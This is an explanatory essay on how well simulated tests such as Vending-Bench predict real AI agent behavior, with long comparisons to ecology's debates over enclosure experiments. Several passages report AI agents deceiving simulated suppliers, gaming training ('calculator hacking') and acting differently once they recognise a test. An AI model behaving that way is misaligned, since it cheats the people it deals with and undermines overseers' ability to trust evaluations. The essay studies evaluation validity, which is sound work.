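# How well simulated environments predict what AI agents do in real deployment

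## What a simulated evaluation is meant to predict

A simulated evaluation tests an AI agent in an artificial setting, such as a mock office, shop or codebase, while software records its actions. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. Developers like these tests because they can repeat them cheaply and a failure harms nobody. They use the results to judge how the agent will behave in production, meaning real use with real users, data and consequences. How well that inference holds depends on how closely the simulation matches production and on what the developer wants to conclude.

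Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a typical case. It gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to make money from a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The agent looks for suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the spot. The test ends early if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance. Suppose an agent finishes with $10,000, and a company must decide whether to give it a real machine and a real bank account. Companies do face this choice. As a next step after the simulated test, the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how that experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

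The company could use the $10,000 as a profit forecast, or only as a sign that this agent will do better than the previous one. It could also ignore the balance and check whether the agent cheated anyone. The same test may be good evidence for one of these uses and nearly worthless for another.

### The parts of a simulated evaluation

The task is the instruction together with the conditions for success. In the vending test, the agent learns at the start that only its final bank balance counts. The task stands in for a real job, where success is rarely defined so clearly. A shop owner also cares about taxes, the lease and whether customers come back, and seldom writes down in advance how much each matters.

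The world program is the software that keeps track of the artificial world and computes what happens next. It takes the place of the market, the weather and the physical machine. The original version of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) used an equation in place of customers, so an agent that learned to price well had learned to price against that equation. A language model assigned each product a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference would cut sales by about 20%. The program then adjusted the result for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, and added random noise.

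A language model played the suppliers, answering the agent's emails with the help of facts about the real companies that a search engine had found. Many other tests use a simulated user, a language model that plays the agent's customer or colleague. Real people may be vaguer, less patient or less honest than these simulated ones. After running real vending machines, Andon Labs added more problems to the second version of its simulation. Some suppliers now try to exploit the agent, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

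The tools replace software accounts, machinery and workers. In the original test, a second AI agent did the physical work of stocking shelves and collecting cash, which a person or a robot would do in a real shop. Each use of a tool moved simulated time forward by between five minutes and five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning, so months of trading passed in five to ten hours of real time. A real shop, by contrast, keeps running between the agent's actions. The runs are still long by the standards of AI testing. A full year in the second version takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, which makes it a simulated long-horizon evaluation, a test in which an agent works through hundreds or thousands of steps.

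The last part is the scorer, the rule or judge that turns the record of a run into a result. It stands in for the owner, customer or regulator who would judge the real work. The choice of rule can change the result even when the agent's conduct is the same. The original vending test counted unsold stock at its wholesale price, while the second version counts only money in the bank, so an agent that ends the year with a full storeroom does well under the first rule and badly under the second. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a customer-service test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and reached a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen. The scorer marked it as a failure.

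A simulated environment can test a real agent, but it has to be the same agent that is deployed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a new tool or a reworded instruction can change behavior enough that the developer is in effect testing a different agent.

Flaws in several parts can add up. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, treats the validity of a test as a product of three shares, for the tasks, the simulated users and the scoring:

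V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(users) × V(scoring)

If a test loses 30% of the valid signal at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% remains. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb that assumes the losses are independent. He could not put a number on the scoring term for any of the benchmarks he examined. The formula is more useful as a reason to check every part of a test than as a way to calculate how good the test is.

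### External validity and five kinds of claim

External validity is the extent to which a result from one setting (here, a simulation) holds in another (real use). Internal validity is whether the result is sound within its own setting. A developer who runs two models a hundred times each in the same simulated vending business can establish beyond reasonable doubt that one of them earns more there. That result is internally valid, but it doesn't establish whether the same model would earn more running a real vending machine.

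To study external validity, one needs a criterion: the real-world outcome that the test should predict. For the vending company this might be monthly profit, the number of complaints or the share of emails to suppliers that contain a lie. A test can predict one of these and miss the others. It also matters what sort of claim the company wants to make about the criterion, and at least five are worth keeping apart:

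- **Direction of a change:** the new model will lie to suppliers less often than the old one.
- **Ranking of models:** of four candidates, this model will earn the most in a real shop.
- **Rate of a behavior:** the agent will grant an unjustified refund in about 2% of complaints.
- **Kinds of failure:** the agent will sometimes invent a rival offer in order to get a lower price.
- **Cause of a failure:** the agent runs out of stock because it loses track of deliveries, and better notes would fix this.

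A simulation can correctly predict whether a misbehavior will become more or less common and still be far off on its rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took past conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted misbehavior in these replies and compared the counts with what happened after release. Among misbehaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But for calculator hacking, their name for one way of gaming the training process, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A manager could usually have relied on the simulation to learn whether things would get better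 or worse, but would have had far too few people if they had planned staffing around the calculator-hacking forecast.

There is a simple reason why direction should be the easier claim. Suppose a simulation reveals only a fraction *b* of the true rate *r* of a behavior, and that *b* is the same for the old model and the new one. Every rate it yields is wrong, but the comparison survives, because the fraction cancels:

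(*b* × *r*(new)) / (*b* × *r*(old)) = *r*(new) / *r*(old)

Something similar seems to happen when language models replace human participants in behavioral experiments. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports that the models sometimes reproduced the direction of a known human effect but reproduced its size much less reliably.

The cancellation fails if *b* differs between models, and a ranking needs it to hold across all the models at once. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make *b* differ. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the vending test, recalled from the published paper how the program computes demand, and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and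 came twelfth. It may be mediocre at running a shop, or it may be good at it but have acted differently because it did not believe the shop was real. In the second case, its rank is weak evidence of how it would trade with real suppliers.

A ranking can also carry over from simulation to deployment for reasons other than the skill being tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench 2 table in September 2026. In December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first of three models in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where agents start real businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner made no sales and lost an average of $89 per business, having spent and attempted less than the other two models. Commercial skill therefore does not explain why the two tables agree.

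A simulation cannot show a kind of failure that its designers gave it no way to register. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and physical smart homes controlled by AI agents. A simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera caught 42 failures that lasted less than a second. Checks that looked only at the final state missed them. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor before applying it to real use, with a larger factor for a less trustworthy simulation. This is sensible when the simulation shows a failure too rarely, but if it never shows the failure, the simulated rate is zero and stays zero after multiplication.

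In other cases, a simulation predicts well what kinds of behavior an agent will show but gives little information about how often. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived simulated suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A company can use these results to decide what to look for in its agent's outgoing mail, but not to estimate how often it will occur, because the designers wrote some of those suppliers to be dishonest.

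Causes are probably the easiest to get wrong, because a score doesn't come with an explanation. The software company Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that scored higher than its predecessor on a test involving database queries. The newer model tended to limit the number of rows each query returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Once an engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared, so the higher score was mostly not due to greater skill.

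Finally, a simulation's predictions have to be more accurate than the naive baseline, which is the forecast that a new model will behave as its predecessor did. That forecast requires no simulation. If little changes from one release to the next, it will usually be close, so an equally close prediction from a simulation is little evidence that the simulation is useful. Williams and colleagues found that their simulation was mostly less accurate than the naive baseline on behaviors whose rates had barely moved, and mostly more accurate where the change was larger.

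### Two older fields with the same problem

Ecologists often cannot experiment on a whole lake, so they build a mesocosm, an enclosed experimental ecosystem larger than a laboratory flask, such as a tank or pond enclosure. They add fertilizer or remove a predator, compare the result with untreated enclosures, and hope to learn how the lake would respond. The walls shut out large fish and rough weather, much as a simulated office leaves out most of what happens in a real one. Ecologists have spent decades comparing enclosures with natural systems and debating whether the smaller version misleads. They have also learned to separate the treatment that an experiment tests from its venue, the setting in which they run it. The analogy is limited because an AI agent, unlike algae, may work out that it is in a simulation.

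A business game is a simulated industry in which players, who know it is a simulation, run competing companies over several rounds of decisions. Business schools have used such games since the 1950s. The vending test is much like a business game with an AI model as the player. Management researchers have followed human players into their careers and compared their game results with measures such as later salary, usually by calculating a correlation called a validity coefficient. Researchers have had little time to build a similar record for AI models. A student who plays a game is still the same person in a job five years later, but a developer may replace a model within months.

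### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether simulations predict real behavior is uneven, and the weakest of it consists of arguments. Reid and colleagues list simplifications that should make a simulation less trustworthy, including short runs, a small set of tools and unnaturally tidy inputs. They also observe that a more elaborate simulation may look more like the real world in general but be harder to match to any particular workplace. A developer can use these arguments to decide where to look for differences between simulated and real behavior, but not to estimate how large those differences are.

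Controlled comparisons directly measure the gap between simulated and real settings by applying the same treatment in both. For example, researchers can add fertilizer to both an enclosure and a lake, or test one agent with both simulated users and real people. Follow-up studies start with a test score and later measure the real-world outcome it was meant to predict. Their weakness is selection, since that outcome is missing for job candidates who are rejected, as those who fail the test often are, and for models that do too badly to be released, as some may.

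Case reports describe a single real deployment, often in detail. They can prove that a failure happens, but they are almost no help in estimating how often. Petersson (2026), in the talk *Vending-Bench*, said that his company cannot run thousands of equivalent radio stations to learn how often an AI presenter would repeat a mistake. When his team replaced the model running a Stockholm cafe, the publicity from the opening had already passed, so comparing revenue before and after the switch is not a fair test of the two models.

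Checked forecasts leave less room for hindsight, because a developer writes down a prediction before releasing the model and then measures the outcome in the same way. Williams and colleagues fixed their main forecasts before looking at the production data, but only after changing their method, which they did after the model's release. Logs of deployed agents at work record the behavior that a simulation is meant to predict, but they can validate the simulation only if someone has run a matching test and kept the result.

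## Ecology's dispute over enclosed experiments

Ecologists have run the same experiments in enclosures and in natural settings, a comparison that AI developers mostly lack. They have added the same fertilizer to bottles of lake water, to mesocosms (larger experimental enclosures) and to whole lakes, and have often got different results. Since the 1990s they have argued about what these differences imply, and much of the argument has been about how to compare two settings fairly.

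Stephen Carpenter, a lake ecologist at the University of Wisconsin, argued against small experiments in a 1996 article, *Microcosm Experiments Have Limited Relevance for Community and Ecosystem Ecology*. A microcosm is an enclosed ecosystem small enough for a laboratory bench, but the dispute soon extended to larger enclosures called mesocosms. In *Evaluating Alternative Explanations in Ecosystem Experiments*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (1998) argued that an experiment should be big and long enough to include the wider and slower processes that constrain the one under study. A study of what limits the growth of grass, for example, may have to account for slow soil formation and for herds of grazing animals that migrate over long distances. Their own work on algae had to account for fish that roam a whole lake, so they experimented on whole lakes.

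Drenner and Mazumder (1999) replied to Carpenter in a comment that borrowed his title, *Microcosm Experiments Have Limited Relevance for Community and Ecosystem Ecology*. They argued that little information supported his suggestion that microcosms are disconnected from natural lakes, and they defended small experiments for both research and training graduate students. Chalcraft, Binckley and Resetarits (2005), in *Experimental Venue and Estimation of Interaction Strength*, later cited that comment for the more specific charge that Carpenter's comparison was confounded, meaning that another factor varied along with the one under test and could also explain the result. If the charge is right, Carpenter had not proved his thesis, but that doesn't show that enclosures are reliable. Testing their reliability requires giving an enclosure and a lake the same treatment.

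David Schindler worked at the Experimental Lakes Area, a group of small lakes in northwestern Ontario that scientists deliberately fertilize or acidify. In *Whole-Ecosystem Experiments* (1998), he compared bottles and mesocosms with whole lakes there and concluded that small experiments often give "highly replicable, but spurious, answers" unless their designers mimic the lake's main processes and inhabitants. Many such experiments are too small for predators, too short for slow-growing organisms, and cut off from the shore and the surrounding land. He also warned that problems of scale are hard to spot without a whole-lake experiment for comparison.

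### What the bottles left out of Lake 227

In the early 1970s, governments around the Great Lakes were deciding whether to restrict phosphorus in detergents. They were worried about eutrophication, in which nutrients build up in a lake until algae overrun it. Algae need phosphorus, nitrogen and carbon, among other things, and stop growing when the scarcest of these, called the limiting nutrient, runs out. If carbon was the limiting nutrient, costly restrictions on phosphorus might achieve nothing.

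The quick way to find the limiting nutrient is a bottle test. Researchers fill bottles with lake water, add a nutrient to some, and measure the growth or photosynthesis of the algae after a few hours or days. If the algae respond to added carbon, carbon was in short supply. *Nutrient cycling in freshwater ecosystems* (Schindler, Lean and Fee, 1975) reports that in such tests on water from Lake 227, carbon was limiting for much of a typical day. Other scientists used such short experiments as proof that controlling phosphorus would fail.

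Schindler's team also experimented on the whole of Lake 227. The lake was a hard test for phosphorus control because it contained only 2 to 3% as much dissolved inorganic carbon as the lower Great Lakes, so a carbon shortage was especially likely to limit algae there. *Eutrophication and Recovery in Experimental Lakes* (Schindler, 1974) reports that the team added 0.5 grams of phosphorus and 6.9 grams of nitrogen per square meter over 21 weeks each year, but no carbon. Within weeks the lake was thick with algae. Chlorophyll, the usual measure of the quantity of algae, was 1 to 5 micrograms per liter in the area's unfertilized lakes in midsummer. In Lake 227 it often passed 100 and at times reached 300.

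The missing carbon came from the air. As the algae used up the carbon dissolved in the water, more carbon dioxide entered through the surface. Schindler, Brunskill and colleagues (1972), in *Atmospheric carbon dioxide*, measured this flow from the chemical make-up of particles in the water and from the rate at which a radioactive tracer gas escaped. Both methods gave about 0.2 grams of carbon per square meter per day. Over a 21-week season, that is roughly 29 grams per square meter, or nearly 60 times the weight of the added phosphorus. Algae typically contain about 40 times as much carbon as phosphorus by weight, so by this rough estimate the air alone could have supplied enough carbon.

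The bottles shut out carbon from the air. The tests correctly showed that the algae were short of carbon when sampled. But the bloom had caused the shortage by using carbon faster than the air replaced it, so anyone who concluded that the shortage was limiting the bloom had cause and effect reversed. Testing more bottles would only have confirmed the mistake. In the terms used for AI tests, the result had internal validity but not external validity.

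The same dispute then arose over nitrogen. In 1975 the researchers reduced the nitrogen they added to Lake 227, and since 1990 they have added only phosphorus, according to *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series* (2025). Bottle tests often indicated a shortage of nitrogen in early summer, but *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* (Schindler, 2012) reports that the total quantity of algae did not fall. Some cyanobacteria (blue-green algae) can take nitrogen from the air. In any one year they supplied only a small part of the nitrogen the lake's algae needed, but much of it sank to the bottom and was later reused, so the lake's stock of nitrogen grew over the years. Schindler imagines visiting scientists who test the water in midsummer without knowing this history. They would find an extreme shortage of nitrogen and recommend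 that people put less of it into the lake, although nobody was adding any.

A week-long test cannot detect a process that takes years, however large the container. Schindler therefore distinguishes the proximate limiting nutrient, whose addition produces growth now, from the ultimate limiting nutrient, which controls the quantity of algae in the long run. The distinction affects cleanup costs. By one estimate he cites, reducing both nitrogen and phosphorus in the Baltic Sea to meet European rules would cost 3.1 billion euros, compared with 0.21 to 0.43 billion for phosphorus alone.

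Schindler's opponents still disagree with him. *Seasonal Patterns of Nitrogen and Phosphorus Limitation in Four German Lakes* (2014) notes that nutrient experiments have found nitrogen limiting about as often as phosphorus, and cites Spivak (2011) for the view that small-scale results carry over to larger systems. Schindler had dismissed one comparison of mesocosms of different sizes because it lasted seven days and included no whole lake. That objection is fair if the comparison is used to make predictions over decades, but weaker if it is used to predict what algae will do over the next week.

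Some small experiments at the Experimental Lakes Area did predict what happened in a whole lake. In Lake 227 itself, enclosures of two to three cubic meters produced no algal bloom unless they received phosphorus. To check this on a whole lake, Schindler's team divided Lake 226 with a vinyl curtain in 1973 and added nitrogen and carbon to both halves, but phosphorus to only one. By early September a bloom covered the half with phosphorus, while the other looked much as it had before. Results from small containers had been misleading about carbon but were correct about phosphorus, so it is hard to call such experiments reliable or unreliable in general.

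Even large enclosures can diverge from the lake around them. One in Blelham Tarn, an English lake, held 10,000 cubic meters, yet its algae slowly declined relative to the lake's because the wall kept out nutrients washing in from the land. In other mesocosms, waves striking the walls stirred the water more than in the lake outside. At the Experimental Lakes Area, the early mesocosms failed to grow the nitrogen-fixing blooms that appeared in fertilized lakes. The mesocosms needed a thermocline, a boundary between warm surface water and cold deep water, to stop nitrogen from the bottom mud returning quickly to the sunlit layer. Levine and Schindler (1992), in *Modification of the N : P ratio in lakes by in situ processes*, built mesocosms with differing amounts of exchange with the mud so they could study the effect of a process that an ordinary enclosure might distort unnoticed.

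Whole-ecosystem experiments outside Ontario have sometimes produced surprises too. *Metabolic and physiochemical responses to a whole-lake experimental increase* (Zwart, Craig and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers raised a lake's dissolved organic carbon, the substance that stains some lakes brown. Some of the effects were the opposite of what bottle experiments and surveys of other lakes had led them to expect. A simulation can therefore be wrong even about the direction of a change, which is usually the easiest thing for it to predict.

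But whole-ecosystem results also need careful interpretation. *Carbon dioxide stimulates lake primary production* (2018) describes experiments in large ponds where the supply of carbon dioxide strongly affected total photosynthesis. This shows that carbon can matter, but it need not contradict the Lake 227 experiment, which tested whether a lack of carbon could prevent a bloom once phosphorus and nitrogen were plentiful.

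### Many small experiments or one large one

Bottle experiments can mislead, but ecologists still use them, mainly because they are easier to replicate than lake experiments. Replication means repeating a treatment on separate units to see how much the results vary by chance. An ecologist can fill twenty tanks in an afternoon, but twenty similar lakes are hard to find and expensive to treat.

Replication reduces only one kind of error. Suppose that enclosures differ from natural lakes by a constant bias *b*, that individual enclosures vary around their own average with a standard deviation *s*, and that a researcher averages *n* of them. Then:

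expected squared error = *b*² + *s*²/*n*

Suppose the bias shared by all the enclosures, *b*, and the standard deviation between them, *s*, are both 10 micrograms of chlorophyll per liter. The typical error of the average across *n* enclosures, √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*), is about 11.2 with four enclosures and still about 10 with a hundred, because adding enclosures doesn't reduce the bias. A result can therefore be both highly replicable and spurious, including when a developer runs an agent through the same simulated shop a thousand times.

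An experiment on a single lake can measure that lake's response without bias, but the result may be a poor guide to other lakes. If lakes vary in their response with a standard deviation of 15, one lake chosen at random has a typical error of 15 as an estimate of the average lake's response, which is worse than the error from the four biased enclosures. Averaging four lakes would reduce the error to 7.5. Realism therefore helps only if the researcher can also average out the differences between lakes, or has reason to think they are small.

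Carpenter and colleagues think that much of the quarrel comes from mixing up two claims. To say that this particular lake responded to the treatment, a researcher needs measurements from before and after, preferably with an untreated lake nearby as a reference:

effect = (treated lake after − before) − (reference lake after − before)

If chlorophyll rises from 4 to 12 in the treated lake and from 4 to 6 in the reference lake, the estimated effect is 8 − 2 = 6. The subtraction removes whatever affected both lakes equally, such as a hot summer. Researchers need to test other lakes to show that lakes in general respond this way. Treating a hundred water samples from one fertilized lake as if they were a hundred fertilized lakes is an error that Hurlbert named pseudoreplication in 1984. In 2004 he reminded ecologists that valid tests exist for some experiments without replicated treatments.

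The subtraction cannot remove the effect of an accident that happens only in the treated lake. Carpenter's group had this problem at Long Lake, which they divided with plastic curtains in 1991. The curtain changed the flow of water in the eastern basin, the water darkened, and the fish population declined. When fertilization began in 1993, at least three things were affecting the algae there: phosphorus, dark water and grazing by tiny crustaceans. The team could not detect the effect of any of them from that one treated basin. After they added two more experimental lakes that differed in fish and water color, they could measure all three effects and how these combined. They concluded that with only a few lakes, it may be better to treat each one differently than to repeat one treatment, because different treatments can help tell rival explanations apart.

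A dispute over Lake 226 shows how long this kind of ambiguity can last. Lewis and Wurtsbaugh interpreted the early data as evidence that nitrogen without phosphorus had increased the algae in one half of the lake. Schindler replied in 2012, almost four decades after the experiment began, that the curtain had leaked phosphorus from the other half on several occasions and that a forest fire had washed in more. His explanation is plausible, and six years of added nitrogen had no visible effect on algae in another basin. But replicating the experiment would have helped average out the effects of accidents such as leaks and fires.

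The evidence from Lake 227 is stronger because the change was so large. Chlorophyll rose from below 5 to above 100, more than it would in an ordinary good year for algae, so there is little doubt that the lake responded to the fertilizer. The wider claim about phosphorus rests on other evidence, including the recovery of Lake Washington, Lake Constance and more than a dozen other waters after people reduced the phosphorus flowing into them. These recoveries are the outcome that managers care about, although they were not controlled experiments.

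### Tadpoles in tanks and ponds

In 2002 David Skelly, an ecologist who works on amphibians, tried to test how an experiment's venue affects its results. He raised spring peeper and wood frog tadpoles at various densities, some in cattle tanks, which ecologists often use as mesocosms, and others in mesh enclosures set into natural ponds. Crowding affected competition among the tadpoles in the tanks but not in the enclosures. Skelly then measured wild wood frog tadpoles in the ponds. The enclosure results predicted their size better than the tank results did, and he concluded that the enclosures were more realistic.

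Chalcraft and colleagues, who had published tank experiments of their own, objected that the tanks and the enclosures differed in much more than venue. They listed these differences and a way to remove each:

| Factor | Enclosures in ponds | Cattle tanks | How to match them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Pond water | Well water | Fill the tanks from the pond |
| Leaf litter | 30 liters from the pond | 600 grams of hardwood litter and rabbit food | Use the same litter in the same amount |
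| Chemical cues | Pass through the mesh | Stay inside each tank | Use solid enclosures, or move water between tanks |
| Shade | Partly closed tree canopy | Open site with shade-cloth lids | Give both the same shade |
| Age | Ponds filled before the tanks | Filled on April 1 and 2, 2001 | Match the filling dates |

Earlier studies had linked all of these factors to tadpole growth or survival except the quantity of litter, whose effect was unknown. Any of them might therefore explain why crowding mattered in one setting but not the other.

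Chemical cues could also have blurred the difference between Skelly's crowded and uncrowded enclosures, which were in the same pond. Tadpoles and their predators release substances that change how other tadpoles feed and grow, and these could drift from one enclosure to another. A single one-gram snail can release enough to affect animals in 250,000 liters of water, the volume of a pond half a meter deep and 500 square meters in area. Wild tadpoles outside the mesh could also have eaten algae that would otherwise have reached the enclosures. If so, crowding may have mattered in the pond after all, but affected every enclosure similarly.

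Chalcraft and colleagues also thought the test of realism was unfair. Skelly had taken the wild tadpoles from the same ponds that held his enclosures, so the enclosed tadpoles shared water, weather and neighbors with the wild ones, while the tadpoles in the tanks did not. Wild tadpoles from a separate group of ponds would have been a fairer standard. The spring peepers were another problem, because they did not live in those ponds that year and appeared there only occasionally. They did badly in the enclosures at every density, perhaps simply because the ponds suited them poorly.

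Then there was a mismatch in the numbers. Skelly's prediction lines related the size of the tadpoles to their density at the start of the experiment. For the wild tadpoles, however, he plotted a density of about 44 per square meter that, according to his critics, reflected the population after many had died. To compare like with like, one has to work back to the starting density:

starting density = final density / share that survived

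Skelly's conclusion depends on what fraction of the wild tadpoles survived, which is unknown. The two prediction lines are equally far from the wild tadpoles' size at a starting density of about 91 per square meter, which corresponds to 48% survival. The enclosures gave the better prediction only if more than 48% survived. In Skelly's own predator-free experiments, 81% survived, which would put the wild starting density at about 54 and favor the enclosures. In a study of natural ponds, at most 8% survived from egg to young frog, which would put the starting density at 550 or more and favor the tanks. The 8% covers a longer period than the experiment, so the right survival figure is probably higher, and it is unclear exactly when Skelly made his counts.

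His chart also unfairly favored the pond enclosures. The range of uncertainty around their results was at least twice as wide as for the tanks, and a wider range is more likely to include the wild value whether or not the method is any good. Similarly, a prediction that an agent will make between zero and a million dollars is likely to be right even if the simulation that produced it is poor.

In a short reply, also titled *Experimental Venue and Estimation of Interaction Strength*, Skelly (2005) wrote that much of the critique reflected a disagreement about which hypothesis he had tested. He has a point, because his original paper described its methods as typical of those practitioners use, and it is reasonable to ask whether tank and enclosure studies give different answers as ecologists run them in practice. A comparison meant to answer that question should keep the well water and the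 rabbit food. But it then compares two packages of methods, so it cannot show that the tanks themselves caused any difference in results. His defense also does not resolve the problems with his claim about realism, which still relies on wild tadpoles from the same ponds and on a doubtful density.

Comparing two settings isolates the effect of the setting only if the researcher matches everything else that can be matched. Gascon and Travis (1992), in *Does the Spatial Scale of Experimentation Matter?*, came closer to this when they raised tadpoles in tanks of different depths. Depth had no significant effect on survival, but crowding stunted the young frogs more severely in shallow tanks. A researcher with only shallow tanks would therefore have overestimated the effect of crowding on size. Comparisons of AI agents in simulated and real workplaces cannot isolate the effect of the setting if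 the model, instructions or tools also change.

How well a mesocosm matches nature does not determine which setting is better for a given purpose. Chalcraft and colleagues argue that mesocosms can show what is possible in nature, even when they poorly predict what happens in one pond in one year.

They also doubt that comparing whole venues is the best use of time. Varying the element that seems to matter usually takes less effort. With water from Lake 227, researchers could have filled two sets of bottles from the same sample and treated them identically, except that one set received carbon dioxide at the rate the lake absorbed it from the air.

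## Where enclosures and natural systems agree

The most obvious difference between a bottle and a lake is size, which researchers can vary while keeping the water and the treatment the same. In *Moving on up*, Spivak, Vanni and Mette (2011) did this in a seven-day experiment with 48 containers of five volumes, from 4-liter plastic tubs to 500,000-liter ponds. They filled all the containers at the same time with well-mixed water from one pond, then added nitrogen and phosphorus to half. For the three smallest volumes, they used both shallow and deep containers, because shape may affect how much light reaches the algae. Each combination of volume, shape and nutrients had three replicates.

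Spivak and colleagues found that fertilizer multiplied the amount of chlorophyll by about 3.9 on average. They compared this with 359 earlier experiments on freshwater algae that live in open water, taken from a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others). Those experiments also lasted about seven days on average, in containers of 0.02 to 3,200 liters, and fertilizer multiplied the amount of algae by about 3.5. The researchers concluded that results from small containers can probably be applied to larger, more natural waters.

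The main evidence was that volume and shape explained little of the variation in the amount of algae. Once the fertilizer had taken effect, volume explained at most 10% of the variation on any sampling day, and shape at most 7%. Nutrients explained 27% on day 2 and 69% on day 5.

However, small and large tanks could hold the same amount of algae on average and still respond differently to fertilizer. Extrapolation depends on that response, measured as the ratio of chlorophyll in fertilized containers to chlorophyll in unfertilized ones. Volume explained between 23% and 53% of the variation in this ratio. A line fitted to all the results rises from about 2.5 in the 4-liter tubs to about 9 in the ponds, but the fit is loose, and much of the pattern came from the tubs, where the algae responded least. Among containers of 20 liters or more, the researchers found no statistically significant differences,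 although with three replicates per treatment they could have missed fairly large ones. The tubs also stood indoors under steady artificial light while everything else was outdoors, so their small size may not be the reason they differed. Skelly's comparison of tanks and ponds had the same weakness.

Shape affected the response to fertilizer on days 2 and 3 but not on days 5 and 7, so researchers who sampled only once could have found an effect or no effect, depending on the day.

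The agreement with the 359 earlier experiments is weaker than it looks from the two averages. In those experiments the response shrank as containers got bigger, the opposite of what Spivak and colleagues found. This trend came from the 137 containers that held less than a liter, and without them the response grew slightly with volume. In the pooled data, containers of intermediate size had the weakest responses, which the researchers could not explain.

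Spivak and colleagues limited their conclusion mainly to simple, direct effects on algae in open water, over the time algae take to grow. They expected container size to matter more for slower processes and for indirect effects, such as when a change in one species affects another through the food web, and they called for experiments to test this. Because they added nitrogen and phosphorus together, their results also cannot show whether experiments in small containers correctly identify which of the two is in short supply, which is what Schindler and his opponents disagree about.

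### Plants on heated plots

To learn how plants will respond to climate change, ecologists often heat small plots with infrared lamps, buried cables or open-topped chambers that trap warmth. Many of these ecologists record phenology, the timing of yearly events such as leafing and flowering. These experiments ought to predict well because heat acts directly on a plant, the response comes within a season, and the plant cannot leave the plot.

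Wolkovich, Cook and colleagues (2012), in *Warming experiments underpredict plant phenological responses to climate change*, compared such experiments with long-term records of wild plants. Their data covered 1,634 species on four continents. For each species in an experiment, they calculated a temperature sensitivity in days per degree Celsius:

sensitivity = (date on heated plots − date on unheated plots) / difference in temperature

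In the long-term records, plants leafed and flowered five to six days earlier for each degree of warming, based on the slope of a line relating the date of the event in each year to that year's average temperature. The experiments underpredicted this advance by a factor of 8.5 for flowering and 4.0 for leafing, so they showed flowering advancing by less than a day per degree. The leafing result is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

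Most of the species in the records were missing from the experiments, so Wolkovich and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 36 species that appeared in both, and the mismatch remained. In the records, these species leafed and flowered more than 4.6 days earlier for each degree of warming. The experiments predicted that they would leaf at about the same time and flower later, which is the opposite of the change in flowering that the records show.

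The length of the experiments does not seem to explain the gap between their results and the records. The experiments lasted 3.8 years on average, compared with 31 years for the records, and the mix of species and genes in a place can change over decades. But Wolkovich and colleagues generally found larger sensitivities in records of five years or less than in records of 31 to 35 years, so short experiments should have overestimated the response. They also found no sign that the amount of heating explained the gap.

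The equipment may have distorted the results. Chambers and heaters tend to dry the soil and reduce the light, both of which can delay plant development. Researchers also often remove the equipment during the snow season, so the snow melts no earlier than usual. Alternatively, the experiments may correctly measure the effect of temperature alone, while the long-term records also include the effects of other changes that come with a warmer climate.

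In *How do climate change experiments alter plot-scale climate?*, Ettinger, Chuine and colleagues (2019) examined daily measurements from 15 experiments that used heaters or cables. The plots often warmed less than planned, and heating dried the soil. Five of the experiments had the data needed to analyze budburst, the opening of buds in spring. Ettinger and colleagues estimated that budburst advanced by 1.91 days per degree of intended warming. Using measured temperature and soil moisture instead raised the estimate to 6.00 days, close to what the long-term records show.

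A rough calculation from their averages shows how this can happen. For each degree of intended warming, infrared heaters running at constant power delivered only about 0.52 degrees:

- Advance from the heat: 0.52 × 6.00 = 3.1 days
- Delay from drier soil: 0.80 percentage points of moisture × 1.51 days per point = 1.2 days
- Net advance: 3.1 − 1.2 = 1.9 days

The near-perfect match with 1.91 is partly luck, because the averages come from different sets of experiments. Ettinger and colleagues thought these two problems might fully explain the gap that Wolkovich and colleagues had found, but that this needed further investigation. Their analysis covered budburst, but the gap was larger for flowering.

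Days per degree is also an awkward measure because it can change even when the plant does not. Suppose a plant leafs once the average daily temperatures, in degrees above zero, add up to 200 (200 degree-days). At a steady 10 degrees this takes 20 days. At 11 degrees it takes 18.2 days, which is 1.8 days sooner for one degree of warming. At 15 degrees it takes 13.3 days, an average of only 1.3 days sooner per degree. Walde, Vitasse and Wolkovich (2025), in *Rethinking the interpretation of spring phenological temperature sensitivity*, argue that we should expect this decline in sensitivity as the climate warms, even if nothing else holds the plants back. *On quantifying the apparent temperature sensitivity of plant phenology* (2020) recommends replacing the measure with models of the underlying process.

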